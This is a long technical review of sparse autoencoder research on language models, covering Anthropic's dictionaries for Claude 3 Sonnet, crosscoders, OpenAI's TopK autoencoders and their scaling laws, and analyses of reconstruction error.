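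None of the 512 neurons detects Arabic script the way the latent does. The team checked the 20 texts that activate each neuron most strongly and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. Most of that neuron's other texts were in English. The latent's direction combines many neurons. Of these, 27 have weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and it is also the best match for the dictionary's Hebrew latent. Examining the neurons one at a time would have given almost no sign that the model represents Arabic script.

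Nanda found a similar pattern on another one-layer model. About 4% of the decoder directions each lay mostly along a single neuron, and another 4% each lay mostly along two to ten neurons. The other 92% were each spread over many neurons.

Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64. Their correlations with the computed scores were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.38, but a low correlation can come from flaws in the score. The base64 score also picks up hexadecimal numbers, which have a separate latent in the dictionary, and the DNA score misses sequences containing spaces, which the DNA latent detects. The team chose all four latents because a program can recognise the text they respond to, so the tests show that clean latents exist but not how common they are.

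### Ratings of ordinary latents

To judge more typical latents, Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the study, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The team thought earlier work had relied too much on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, since many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept at their highest activations. They therefore divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them.

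Jermyn formed a hypothesis about what the latent or neuron represents and scored it out of 14. The score combined Jermyn's confidence in the hypothesis, its specificity, and its fit with both the activating tokens and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis.

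A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but one person who had worked on the project gave all the scores. The sample also left out 168 dead latents and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the hypotheses better than those with weaker ones. The team noted that this could mean the directions were slightly wrong, because a latent at a small angle to the true feature would behave inconsistently at low values.

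Latents also scored higher than neurons in an automated test. Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron, then used that description to judge which tokens the latent or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### How much of the layer the dictionary covers

A dictionary can contain many clear latents and still miss most of what a layer does. To measure its coverage, the team compared three versions of the transformer. The original has loss L. In the second, zeros replace the MLP's activations, which gives a higher loss, L₀. In the third, the autoencoder's reconstructions replace them, which gives a loss L̂ somewhere in between. The share of the MLP's contribution that the dictionary recovers is

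(L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

For the main dictionary, the share was 79%. A dictionary with 131,072 latents and a suitable penalty reached 94.5%.

Every latent counts towards these figures, including those nobody can interpret, so the figures don't measure how much of the layer anyone understands. Bricken and colleagues also expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percentage point would take more latents than the last.

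To test whether the latents reflected patterns in the text that would show up in any network, the team also shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the team could make little sense of them. It concluded that the richer latents in the original dictionary depended on what the transformer had learned.

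Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find many latents that respond to a particular word in a particular setting. In one of the larger dictionaries, more than a hundred respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different setting, such as mathematics or physics. A model could do without these by representing "the" and "physics" separately and combining them. The L1 penalty may be responsible, because it favours one active latent over two. But the researchers suspected that the model does have such features to some extent. They reasoned that a feature dedicated to the nouns that follow "the" in physics allows more precise predictions than adding a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics.

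Other latents interact through the text the model generates. One activates on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and another activates on underscores and makes a word in capitals more likely. Together they can produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. In a larger dictionary, a chain of latents reproduces part of a standard legal phrase from software licences, which the model had probably seen many times in training.

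### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, or whether anyone could afford it. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron would need about 20 billion weights for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The company did not disclose Sonnet's size.

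The team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold more abstract concepts. They also suspected that large models often spread the computation of one feature over several layers. The residual stream sums the layers' outputs, so it should combine the parts of such a feature.

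The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute can train a large dictionary for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. The team tried many combinations and recorded the one with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The lowest loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute cut it by about the same fraction. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to set the number of steps for the largest run.

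| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations with an L0 below 300, so fewer than one in 100,000 latents in the largest dictionary was active on an average token. That dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live latents.

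The team counted a latent as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. This may overstate the number of dead latents, because a latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of never activating in the sample.

As in the smaller study, the latents were not copies of neurons. The team compared a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the highest correlation with any neuron was 0.3 or lower. In a manual check of 50 random latents and 50 random neurons, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

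### Other languages, images and errors in code

Many latents respond to the same concept in different languages. The team gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. A latent they had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" from other text had the highest average activation of any latent on each sentence.

The team trained the autoencoders only on text, but Sonnet also accepts images, and many latents responded to those too. One latent that activated on discussions of software backdoors also activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The model thus seems to use some of the same directions for text and images. Some latents were active on almost any picture, so to find the ones specific to a picture of the bridge, the team first removed those that were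 also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

The study's most thorough investigation of a single latent started with a short Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". The latent was active almost continuously from the typo onward. It also activated on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It didn't activate on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. But it did activate on code with no typo that divided by zero, and on a function call with an invalid input. Texts from the training data that activated it included array overflows and attempts to add a string to a number. The team concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

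Up to this point, the researchers had shown only what the latent detects. When they fixed it at three times its highest observed value, Sonnet responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they fixed it at minus five times that maximum on the code with the typo, Sonnet gave the output that the corrected code would have produced. When they also added another Python prompt at the end of the text, Sonnet rewrote the function without the mistake, although this result depended on the exact wording of the input. These values are well outside the latent's normal range, so these experiments show that the direction can control how the model handles errors, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use.

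Another latent activates on functions that perform addition, whatever their names. If a function named "bar" calls a second function that adds two numbers, the latent activates on "bar", but not if the second function multiplies them. When the team fixed this latent at a high value and asked Sonnet to run code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model's output was 3, with an explanation that the function returned a sum.

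### Rare concepts and larger dictionaries

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To see whether the dictionaries had latents for the boroughs, the team gave the model each borough's name and took the five latents most active on the name's last token. Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the borough. Even in the largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

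The test could miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor description, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. But the team found the same pattern with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Nearly all concepts that were common in the training text had a latent, while most rare ones did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts.

For each dictionary, the team found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent. This frequency was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had 12 million live latents, so it had an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurs slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

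Training such a dictionary would take an extremely large amount of compute. If a concept must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for an autoencoder to learn it, as the team suggested, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. The compute needed to process each token also grows with the number of latents, so the total compute grows roughly with the square of that number.

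The team could not tell whether a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training text or in the autoencoder's mattered, because the two texts were very similar. The model may represent rare concepts less distinctly, or the autoencoder may see too few examples of them. Korznikov and colleagues found a bias against rare features in artificial tests, which shows that the second cause can be enough by itself.

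An autoencoder can also preserve a concept in its reconstruction without having a dedicated latent for it. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but a user who searched the dictionary for "New York City" would find nothing.

### Limits that the researchers named

Bricken and colleagues had described themselves as "wandering in the dark" because they lacked a systematic way to recognise good latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the same problem. Researchers can measure and minimise the training loss precisely, but it is only a proxy for interpretability, and nobody knows the right balance between reconstruction and sparsity. The scaling laws therefore show how to reach a low loss with little compute, which may not produce the most useful dictionary.

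The evidence was also stronger for specificity than for sensitivity. The team could collect the texts that activate a latent and check whether they fit its label, but had no reliable way to produce an unbiased sample of texts about an abstract concept and check how many activate the latent. This matters most if someone wants to use a latent as an alarm, because the failures would be texts about the concept that don't activate it.

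The team estimated that Sonnet probably had orders of magnitude more features than the dictionaries contained. They thought that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take far more computing power than training Sonnet. They also believed that shrinkage from the L1 penalty did significant harm, whatever the size of the dictionary. Choosing the residual stream only partly solved the problem of features spread over several layers, since a dictionary for the middle layer can't include what later layers add.

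Some of the latents attracted attention because they concerned deception, flattery, bias or biological weapons. The researchers advised against reading much into their existence. A model trained on many stories about betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal, and a model can have a latent for lying without lying itself. The researchers called these latents plausibly useful for safety but wrote that the study did not show that any of them were.

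### Crosscoders and turn-averaged autoencoders

Anthropic's next design addressed the problem of features that span layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several layers at once. If xˡ is the activation at layer l, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e¹x¹ + W_e²x² + … + b_e)

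x̂ˡ = W_dˡ f + b_dˡ

Each latent has one value per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer. A feature that persists through ten layers can therefore take up one latent, instead of one in each of ten separate autoencoders.

The team compared a crosscoder on an 18-layer model with 18 ordinary autoencoders, one for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss, but it described all 18 layers with far fewer active latents. Most latents were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it. Their directions also changed considerably from layer to layer, so a direction that represents a concept in one layer may not represent it in another.

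A crosscoder can also read from two models at once to find how they differ, but the results have proved harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to be more polysemantic than shared ones.

By January 2025 Anthropic had also replaced the plain ReLU with a JumpReLU and the L1 penalty with one based on tanh(4a), where a is the latent's value (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). The new penalty rises steeply near zero and is almost flat once a reaches 1, so it discourages weak activations but hardly shrinks strong ones. The researchers had tried a tanh penalty in 2024 but abandoned it because it made the latents less interpretable, though they did not understand why. The 2025 method also adds a small penalty on inactive latents, which greatly reduced the number of dead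 ones.

The most recent change is to the autoencoder's input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described two obstacles to using latents to study long conversations. Each token has its own active latents, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of values to interpret, and many latents track syntax or individual words. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the residual stream over all tokens in a conversation turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. Averaging largely cancels out details that change from token to token and preserves properties that persist throughout the turn, such as its topic or tone.

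They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, using an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, of which an average of 128 were active at a time. Turns in their training data averaged about 170 tokens. For a turn of that length, an ordinary autoencoder with the same average number of active latents per token gives more than 21,000 latent values, while the turn-averaged one gives about 128.

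In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the model wrongly answered 95. The ordinary autoencoder's top latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while one of the turn-averaged autoencoder's active latents was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two autoencoders on 2,000 turns. For the ordinary autoencoder, they used the latents that reached the highest values anywhere in the turn. Sonnet judged the turn-averaged latents to be the fuller description about 80% of the time. However, it picked out the right turn from ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often identify particular words.

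Averaging also removes most of the information the model uses to predict the next token. When Der and colleagues applied the turn-averaged autoencoder to single tokens, the squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the activations, so a reconstruction of all zeros would have been more accurate. The ordinary autoencoder's error was 0.16 by the same measure.

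## OpenAI's k-sparse autoencoders, scaling laws and reconstruction error

In Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about two-thirds of the latents were dead, and the L1 penalty shrank the values of the rest. A few weeks later, in June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which introduced a training method that dropped the penalty and kept nearly all latents alive. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019, and on a series of larger models up to GPT-4.

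The OpenAI team took activations from the residual stream, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths through GPT-4. They expected layers near the end to hold many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also scaled every activation to length 1 so that unusually large ones would not dominate the error.

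### Keeping the k largest latents

The design goes back to a 2013 paper on image data by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The encoder computes a value for every latent, then a function called TopK keeps the k largest values and sets all the others to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

The decoder is the same as in Anthropic's design. Suppose a tiny autoencoder has six latents, k is 2, and the encoder computes 2.1, 0.3, −0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.1. TopK returns (2.1, 0, 0, 1.6, 0, 0), and the decoder adds 2.1 times the first direction to 1.6 times the fourth. A ReLU would keep all five positive values.

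TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance, so training needs no sparsity penalty and researchers have no λ to adjust. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Dropping the L1 penalty also removes the cause of shrinkage.

Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. For each activation, they froze the set of active latents and adjusted only their values to minimise the reconstruction error. In ReLU autoencoders, the best values were higher on average than those the encoder had computed, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and showed no bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must have some advantage besides avoiding shrinkage.

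TopK reconstructed GPT-2 small's activations more accurately than ReLU at the same L0 with 32,768 latents, and the gap grew with dictionary size. TopK did about as well as the Gated design, in which one part of the encoder determines which latents are active and another estimates their values.

TopK autoencoders adapt closely to the value of k used in training. Keeping slightly more than k latents active after training lowers the reconstruction error a little, but keeping many more makes it much worse. Adding a second loss term, equal to one-eighth of the error with 4k latents active, solved this but slightly raised the error at k.

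### Keeping latents alive

TopK does not prevent dead latents, because a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient. Gao and colleagues found that as many as 90% of latents died without countermeasures.

They made two changes. At the start of training, they set each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, so each latent initially detected the same direction it wrote. The two sets of weights could then diverge during training.

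They also added an auxiliary loss, which they called AuxK. During training, they flagged a latent as dead if it had not activated for about 10 million tokens. For each activation, they computed the reconstruction error e of the main autoencoder, took the 512 dead latents with the highest values, and used these alone to build an estimate ê of that error:

e = x − x̂

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

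Dead latents still do not affect x̂, but they now affect ê, so they receive a gradient that pushes them towards reconstructing what the live latents miss. Unlike Anthropic's resampling, AuxK acts at every training step. It increases computation by about 10%. In OpenAI's largest autoencoder, 7% of latents were dead.

### Later variants and the dictionaries of 2026

TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether it is a full stop or a technical term. Gao and colleagues suspected that fixing only the average number would be better. BatchTopK does this by keeping the B × k largest values across a batch of B activations, a rule that *CFM* (2026) applies to image data. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, which also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Matryoshka autoencoders train several nested dictionaries at once, so the first few thousand latents, for instance,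 must reconstruct the activation without the rest.

The Matryoshka design is meant to keep broad latents from splitting into narrow ones as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues report that on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for autoencoders, absorption got worse with dictionary size in every design except Matryoshka. That result concerns only latents for the first letter of a word. In experiments on board games, where researchers know the correct features, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other designs.

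The large open dictionaries differ in their activation functions but share parts of OpenAI's method. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. It uses TopK with k set to 50 or 100, and the auxiliary loss with OpenAI's weight of 1/32. Almost all of its autoencoders had negligible numbers of dead latents at the end of training. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses the same auxiliary loss on a vision model.

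*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss for Google's Gemma 3 models, because earlier comparisons had found JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. Its penalty grows with the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which gives some of TopK's direct control over sparsity. It also starts each encoder as a copy of its decoder and uses a version of OpenAI's code for skipping calculations on inactive latents.

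These dictionaries are all much smaller than OpenAI's largest. Those in *Qwen-Scope* have between about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, and the largest in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million. These projects have instead covered many layers and models.

### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues measured how reconstruction error depends on dictionary size. They divided the squared error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so a value of 0.3 means 30% of the variance is unexplained.

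Like Anthropic, the OpenAI team found that the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute follows a power law. But they doubted that this was a good way to choose a dictionary's size, because researchers train autoencoders for their latents, and a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach whether or not its latents are better. The team therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this required grew more slowly than the number of latents n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents needed only four to five times as many tokens. The team noted that this trend could not continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually be trained on almost no data.

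For fully trained autoencoders on GPT-4, they fitted one formula to both n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The formula is easier to read with the numbers filled in:

L(n, k) = 0.61 k^0.26 n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 k^−0.085

Only the first term depends on n. It shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when k is larger. Each doubling of n removes about 11% of it at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. The second term is a floor that no increase in n can lower. The formula gives these errors:

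| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary 128 times as large lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and no number of latents would bring it below 0.20. The formula holds only while k is much smaller than the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

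The formula fitted the data much better with an error floor than without one, which surprised the team. With unlimited latents, a dictionary could contain a direction for every possible activation and rebuild each one perfectly with a single active latent. Such a dictionary would be useless, but its error would be zero.

They tentatively suggested that activations contain components with little structure, or even pure noise, which an autoencoder can learn only extremely slowly. To test this, they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. The error fell in proportion to about n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 on real activations. A mixture of structure and noise would make the error curve flatten out, much as a true floor would.

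The activations of larger language models are also harder to reconstruct. With k fixed at 32, autoencoders trained on the larger models in the GPT-4 series needed more latents to reach the same error, and each increase in the number of latents reduced the error less.

### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

The team trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They split it into 512 parts to fit it in memory. Since only k latents are active on each token, they could skip most of the multiplications in the decoder and in the gradients, which in theory cuts the total computation by up to a factor of six. They ran out of compute before the error stopped falling, so this autoencoder is not one of the fully trained ones used to fit the scaling law.

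GPT-4's latents tended to be more complex than those of GPT-2 small. Some activated on the same concept in several languages, and others on technical concepts such as rings in algebra. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), includes a latent that activates on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

OpenAI also acknowledged in the announcement that many latents activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent, and that the team had no good way to check its interpretations. OpenAI thought that a full map of the concepts in a leading model might require billions or trillions of latents.

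### Four measures of quality

A low reconstruction error does not make a dictionary useful, so Gao and colleagues compared their autoencoders on four other measures.

Downstream loss measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. TopK's advantage over other designs was larger on downstream loss than on reconstruction error.

To test whether a dictionary contains features that people would expect, the team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a product review is positive, whether a text is base64, and whether a named person is a journalist. For each task they fitted a simple classifier to one latent at a time and recorded the score of the best latent. The scores improved during training, although the autoencoder was not trained on the labels. The measure takes little compute, but it assumes that the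 model is likely to represent the 61 concepts separately.

Explainability depends more than the other measures on how researchers test it. Earlier automated scores were based mainly on whether an explanation covered all the cases in which a neuron or latent is active. For example, the explanation "the word stop" got a high score for a neuron that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", even though that explanation predicts many activations that never happen. The team therefore measured both recall, the share of real activations that an explanation predicts, and precision, the share of predicted activations that are real.

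Checking precision with English explanations would have been too expensive, so OpenAI's researchers used Neuron to Graph. This method takes texts that activate a latent, finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it, and tests which tokens can be swapped out. The result is a set of short token patterns. TopK latents had at least 1.5 times the recall of ReLU latents and only slightly lower precision. But these patterns can't express abstract concepts, so a latent may score badly because the method is too simple to describe it.

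The last measure is how narrowly each latent affects the output. The team removed one latent at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded how much every possible token's score changed at that position and the following ones, over a span of 16 tokens. They then divided the square of the sum of the absolute changes by the sum of their squares. This ratio acts as a count of affected scores, since it equals 2 when two scores change equally and the rest stay the same. By this count, removing a latent affected 10–14% of the scores, compared with about 60% for removing a single coordinate of the residual stream. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so even 10% is around 5,000 scores at each position.

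Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures, while the effect of k was mixed. With more active latents, the dictionaries contained better matches for the 61 concepts and each latent had a narrower effect on the output, but the latents' activations became harder to explain with token patterns.

These trends broke down at k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The autoencoder learned many latents that are active on a large share of tokens, and the effects of removing them became broad again. The explanation scores of small dictionaries still went up, because it is easy to predict the activations of a latent that is almost always active.

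A similar conflict appeared across layers in GPT-2 small. Latents from early layers were easier to explain with token patterns, while those from later layers matched the 61 concepts better and had narrower effects.

A small relative reconstruction error can also cause a large increase in downstream loss. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation for the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others. Autoencoders reconstruct it very accurately relative to its size, yet replacing it with its reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than replacing any other token's activation. Later tokens seem to use this activation as a default target for attention, so even a small relative error in it matters.

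### Converting lost accuracy into compute

Language models are usually scored by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises this loss. Bricken and colleagues had reported the share of an MLP's reduction in loss that the reconstruction preserves, using the loss with the MLP's activations set to zero as the baseline.

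When zeros replace an MLP's activations, the residual stream still carries information past the MLP, but replacing the residual stream itself with zeros deletes everything the model has computed up to that layer. Almost any reconstruction looks good compared with that baseline. OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder scored 98.2% against it.

Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote and proposed a different measure. A language model's loss falls predictably with more training compute, so they estimated how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as GPT-4 has with the autoencoder inserted. They arrived at 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

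Both figures describe the same autoencoder. The criticism of the percentage found a wider audience through Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts by an interpretability researcher. A reply in the discussion gives a worked example. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with zeros has a loss of 13, and the model with the autoencoder has a loss of 3. The share recovered is

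(13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91%

but a rise from 2 to 3 is a massive loss of ability. With the same endpoints, a score of 98.2% would correspond to a loss of 2.2. Since each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last, even a rise of 0.2 can cancel most of the compute that went into a model.

Bushnaq argued that this is easy to miss because most studies report losses on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse. OpenAI's 10% was the best result Bushnaq knew of. Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders would score between 1% and 10%, but found it hard to convert other studies' results to the same measure. All these figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, but studying how latents in different layers interact may require inserting several at once.

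In reply, Leo Gao broadly agreed and wrote that the share recovered from a baseline of zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers". Gao added that reconstruction is only one side of quality and proposed explainability as the other. Progress would then mean a better combination of the two.

Another participant pointed out that compute figures are hard to obtain because they require a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model, and thought that an autoencoder could be useful even if the loss measured in compute was large. The 10% for GPT-4 is a share of training compute and does not mean that the dictionary contains 10% of the model's features.

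One way to reduce the damage is to change the language model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark kept the autoencoder fixed and fine-tuned the model to suit it, using a small number of extra weights. This removed 30–55% of the performance loss, according to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics. The drawback is that researchers then study a slightly altered version of the model they wanted to explain.

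### The structure of the error

If the error consisted only of rare features that the dictionary had no room for, a larger dictionary would eventually capture them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what autoencoders leave out, using open dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error vector from the original activation, then split the error into two parts:

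x − x̂ = Bx + r

Bx is the part of the error that a linear map can predict from x, and r is the rest, which they called nonlinear error. For example, if an autoencoder's only error were that it always ignored one direction, the error would be a linear function of x and r would be zero.

The linear part was large, accounting for between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error across dictionaries. Some of the autoencoders' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this does not explain the result, because Bx pointed in a clearly different direction from x. Whole regions of the activation space therefore seem to be hard for these autoencoders to learn. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

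The linear part of the reconstruction error shrank as dictionaries grew, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed nearly constant at a given L0 across very different dictionary sizes. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary with the same number of active latents will never remove the nonlinear part. In other layers, the nonlinear part did fall somewhat with size, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

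Engels and colleagues then tested whether the nonlinear part could still be a sum of undiscovered features. They trained one autoencoder on each part of the error from a single Gemma dictionary with about 16,000 latents. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small and come from one dictionary, so they suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, but not that it contains none.

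The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, whichever part they added.

The team kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for the best code for each activation. This lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so most of that part doesn't come from the encoder's choice of latents. Autoencoders on the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the layer could predict 4–14% of the nonlinear part.

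Measurements from 2026 still show substantial reconstruction errors, whose size depends on what researchers count. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares 44 released dictionaries by how much of the total variance they leave unexplained, and how much of the content that remains once the massive activations are set aside. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with 38 active leaves 22.6% of the total variance and 23.8% of the content unexplained. With 76 active, the figures are 18.6% and 19.7%.

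The correction is small there, but comparisons between dictionaries can be misleading if their makers treat extreme activations differently. The Qwen team removed very large activations before training but did not state the threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drops the beginning-of-text token and any activation more than ten times a reference length.

Reconstructions can damage the model's predictions even when explained variance is high and measured consistently. He and colleagues found that their autoencoders explained a substantial share of the variance at almost every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. But when they inserted reconstructions from the residual stream or the MLPs into the model, the damage to its predictions was small in the first two layers, much larger over the next few, and then gradually smaller in deeper ones. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, Gao and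 colleagues had found that the damage increased with each layer. According to Shi and colleagues, the two measures can diverge because squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and a direction with little variation may still have a large effect on what the model does.

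## Apollo Research's autoencoders trained on the model's output

Researchers at Apollo objected to ordinary sparse autoencoders mainly because of this mismatch between squared error and a direction's effect on the model. One of them, Lee Sharkey, had helped test such autoencoders in the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Latents against other directions

Sharkey was the only one of that study's five authors at Apollo. The first three worked with EleutherAI, an open research group. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 numbers per token in those streams. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

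Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score to compare latents with other directions. GPT-4 described a latent from texts that activate it, GPT-3.5 predicted the latent's activations from the description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five latents of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so even a dictionary with a good average score contained latents whose descriptions predicted their activations poorly.

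The team scored 150 directions from each of several methods. The baselines were the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal components (the directions along which the data varies most) and independent components (directions chosen to be statistically independent). In the early layers of the residual stream, the latents scored far higher than all the baselines, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as the independent components, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than the baselines. The researchers suspected that the scoring method was partly responsible, because GPT-4 was given only the inputs that activate a latent, while late latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output.

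In the MLP layers, many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score.

A second test asked whether the latents matter to the model's behaviour. In the indirect object task, a model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. The researchers ran the model on a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place and recorded the latents' values, f̄. They then ran the original sentence and moved a chosen set of latents to the recorded values:

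x′ = x + Σ (f̄ᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

If the chosen latents represent the name, the model should now answer Vanessa. The team measured the remaining gap with the KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing the latents reduced the gap by a given amount with fewer and smaller changes than editing principal components did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The result covers one simple task, but it is evidence that the model uses what these latents represent.

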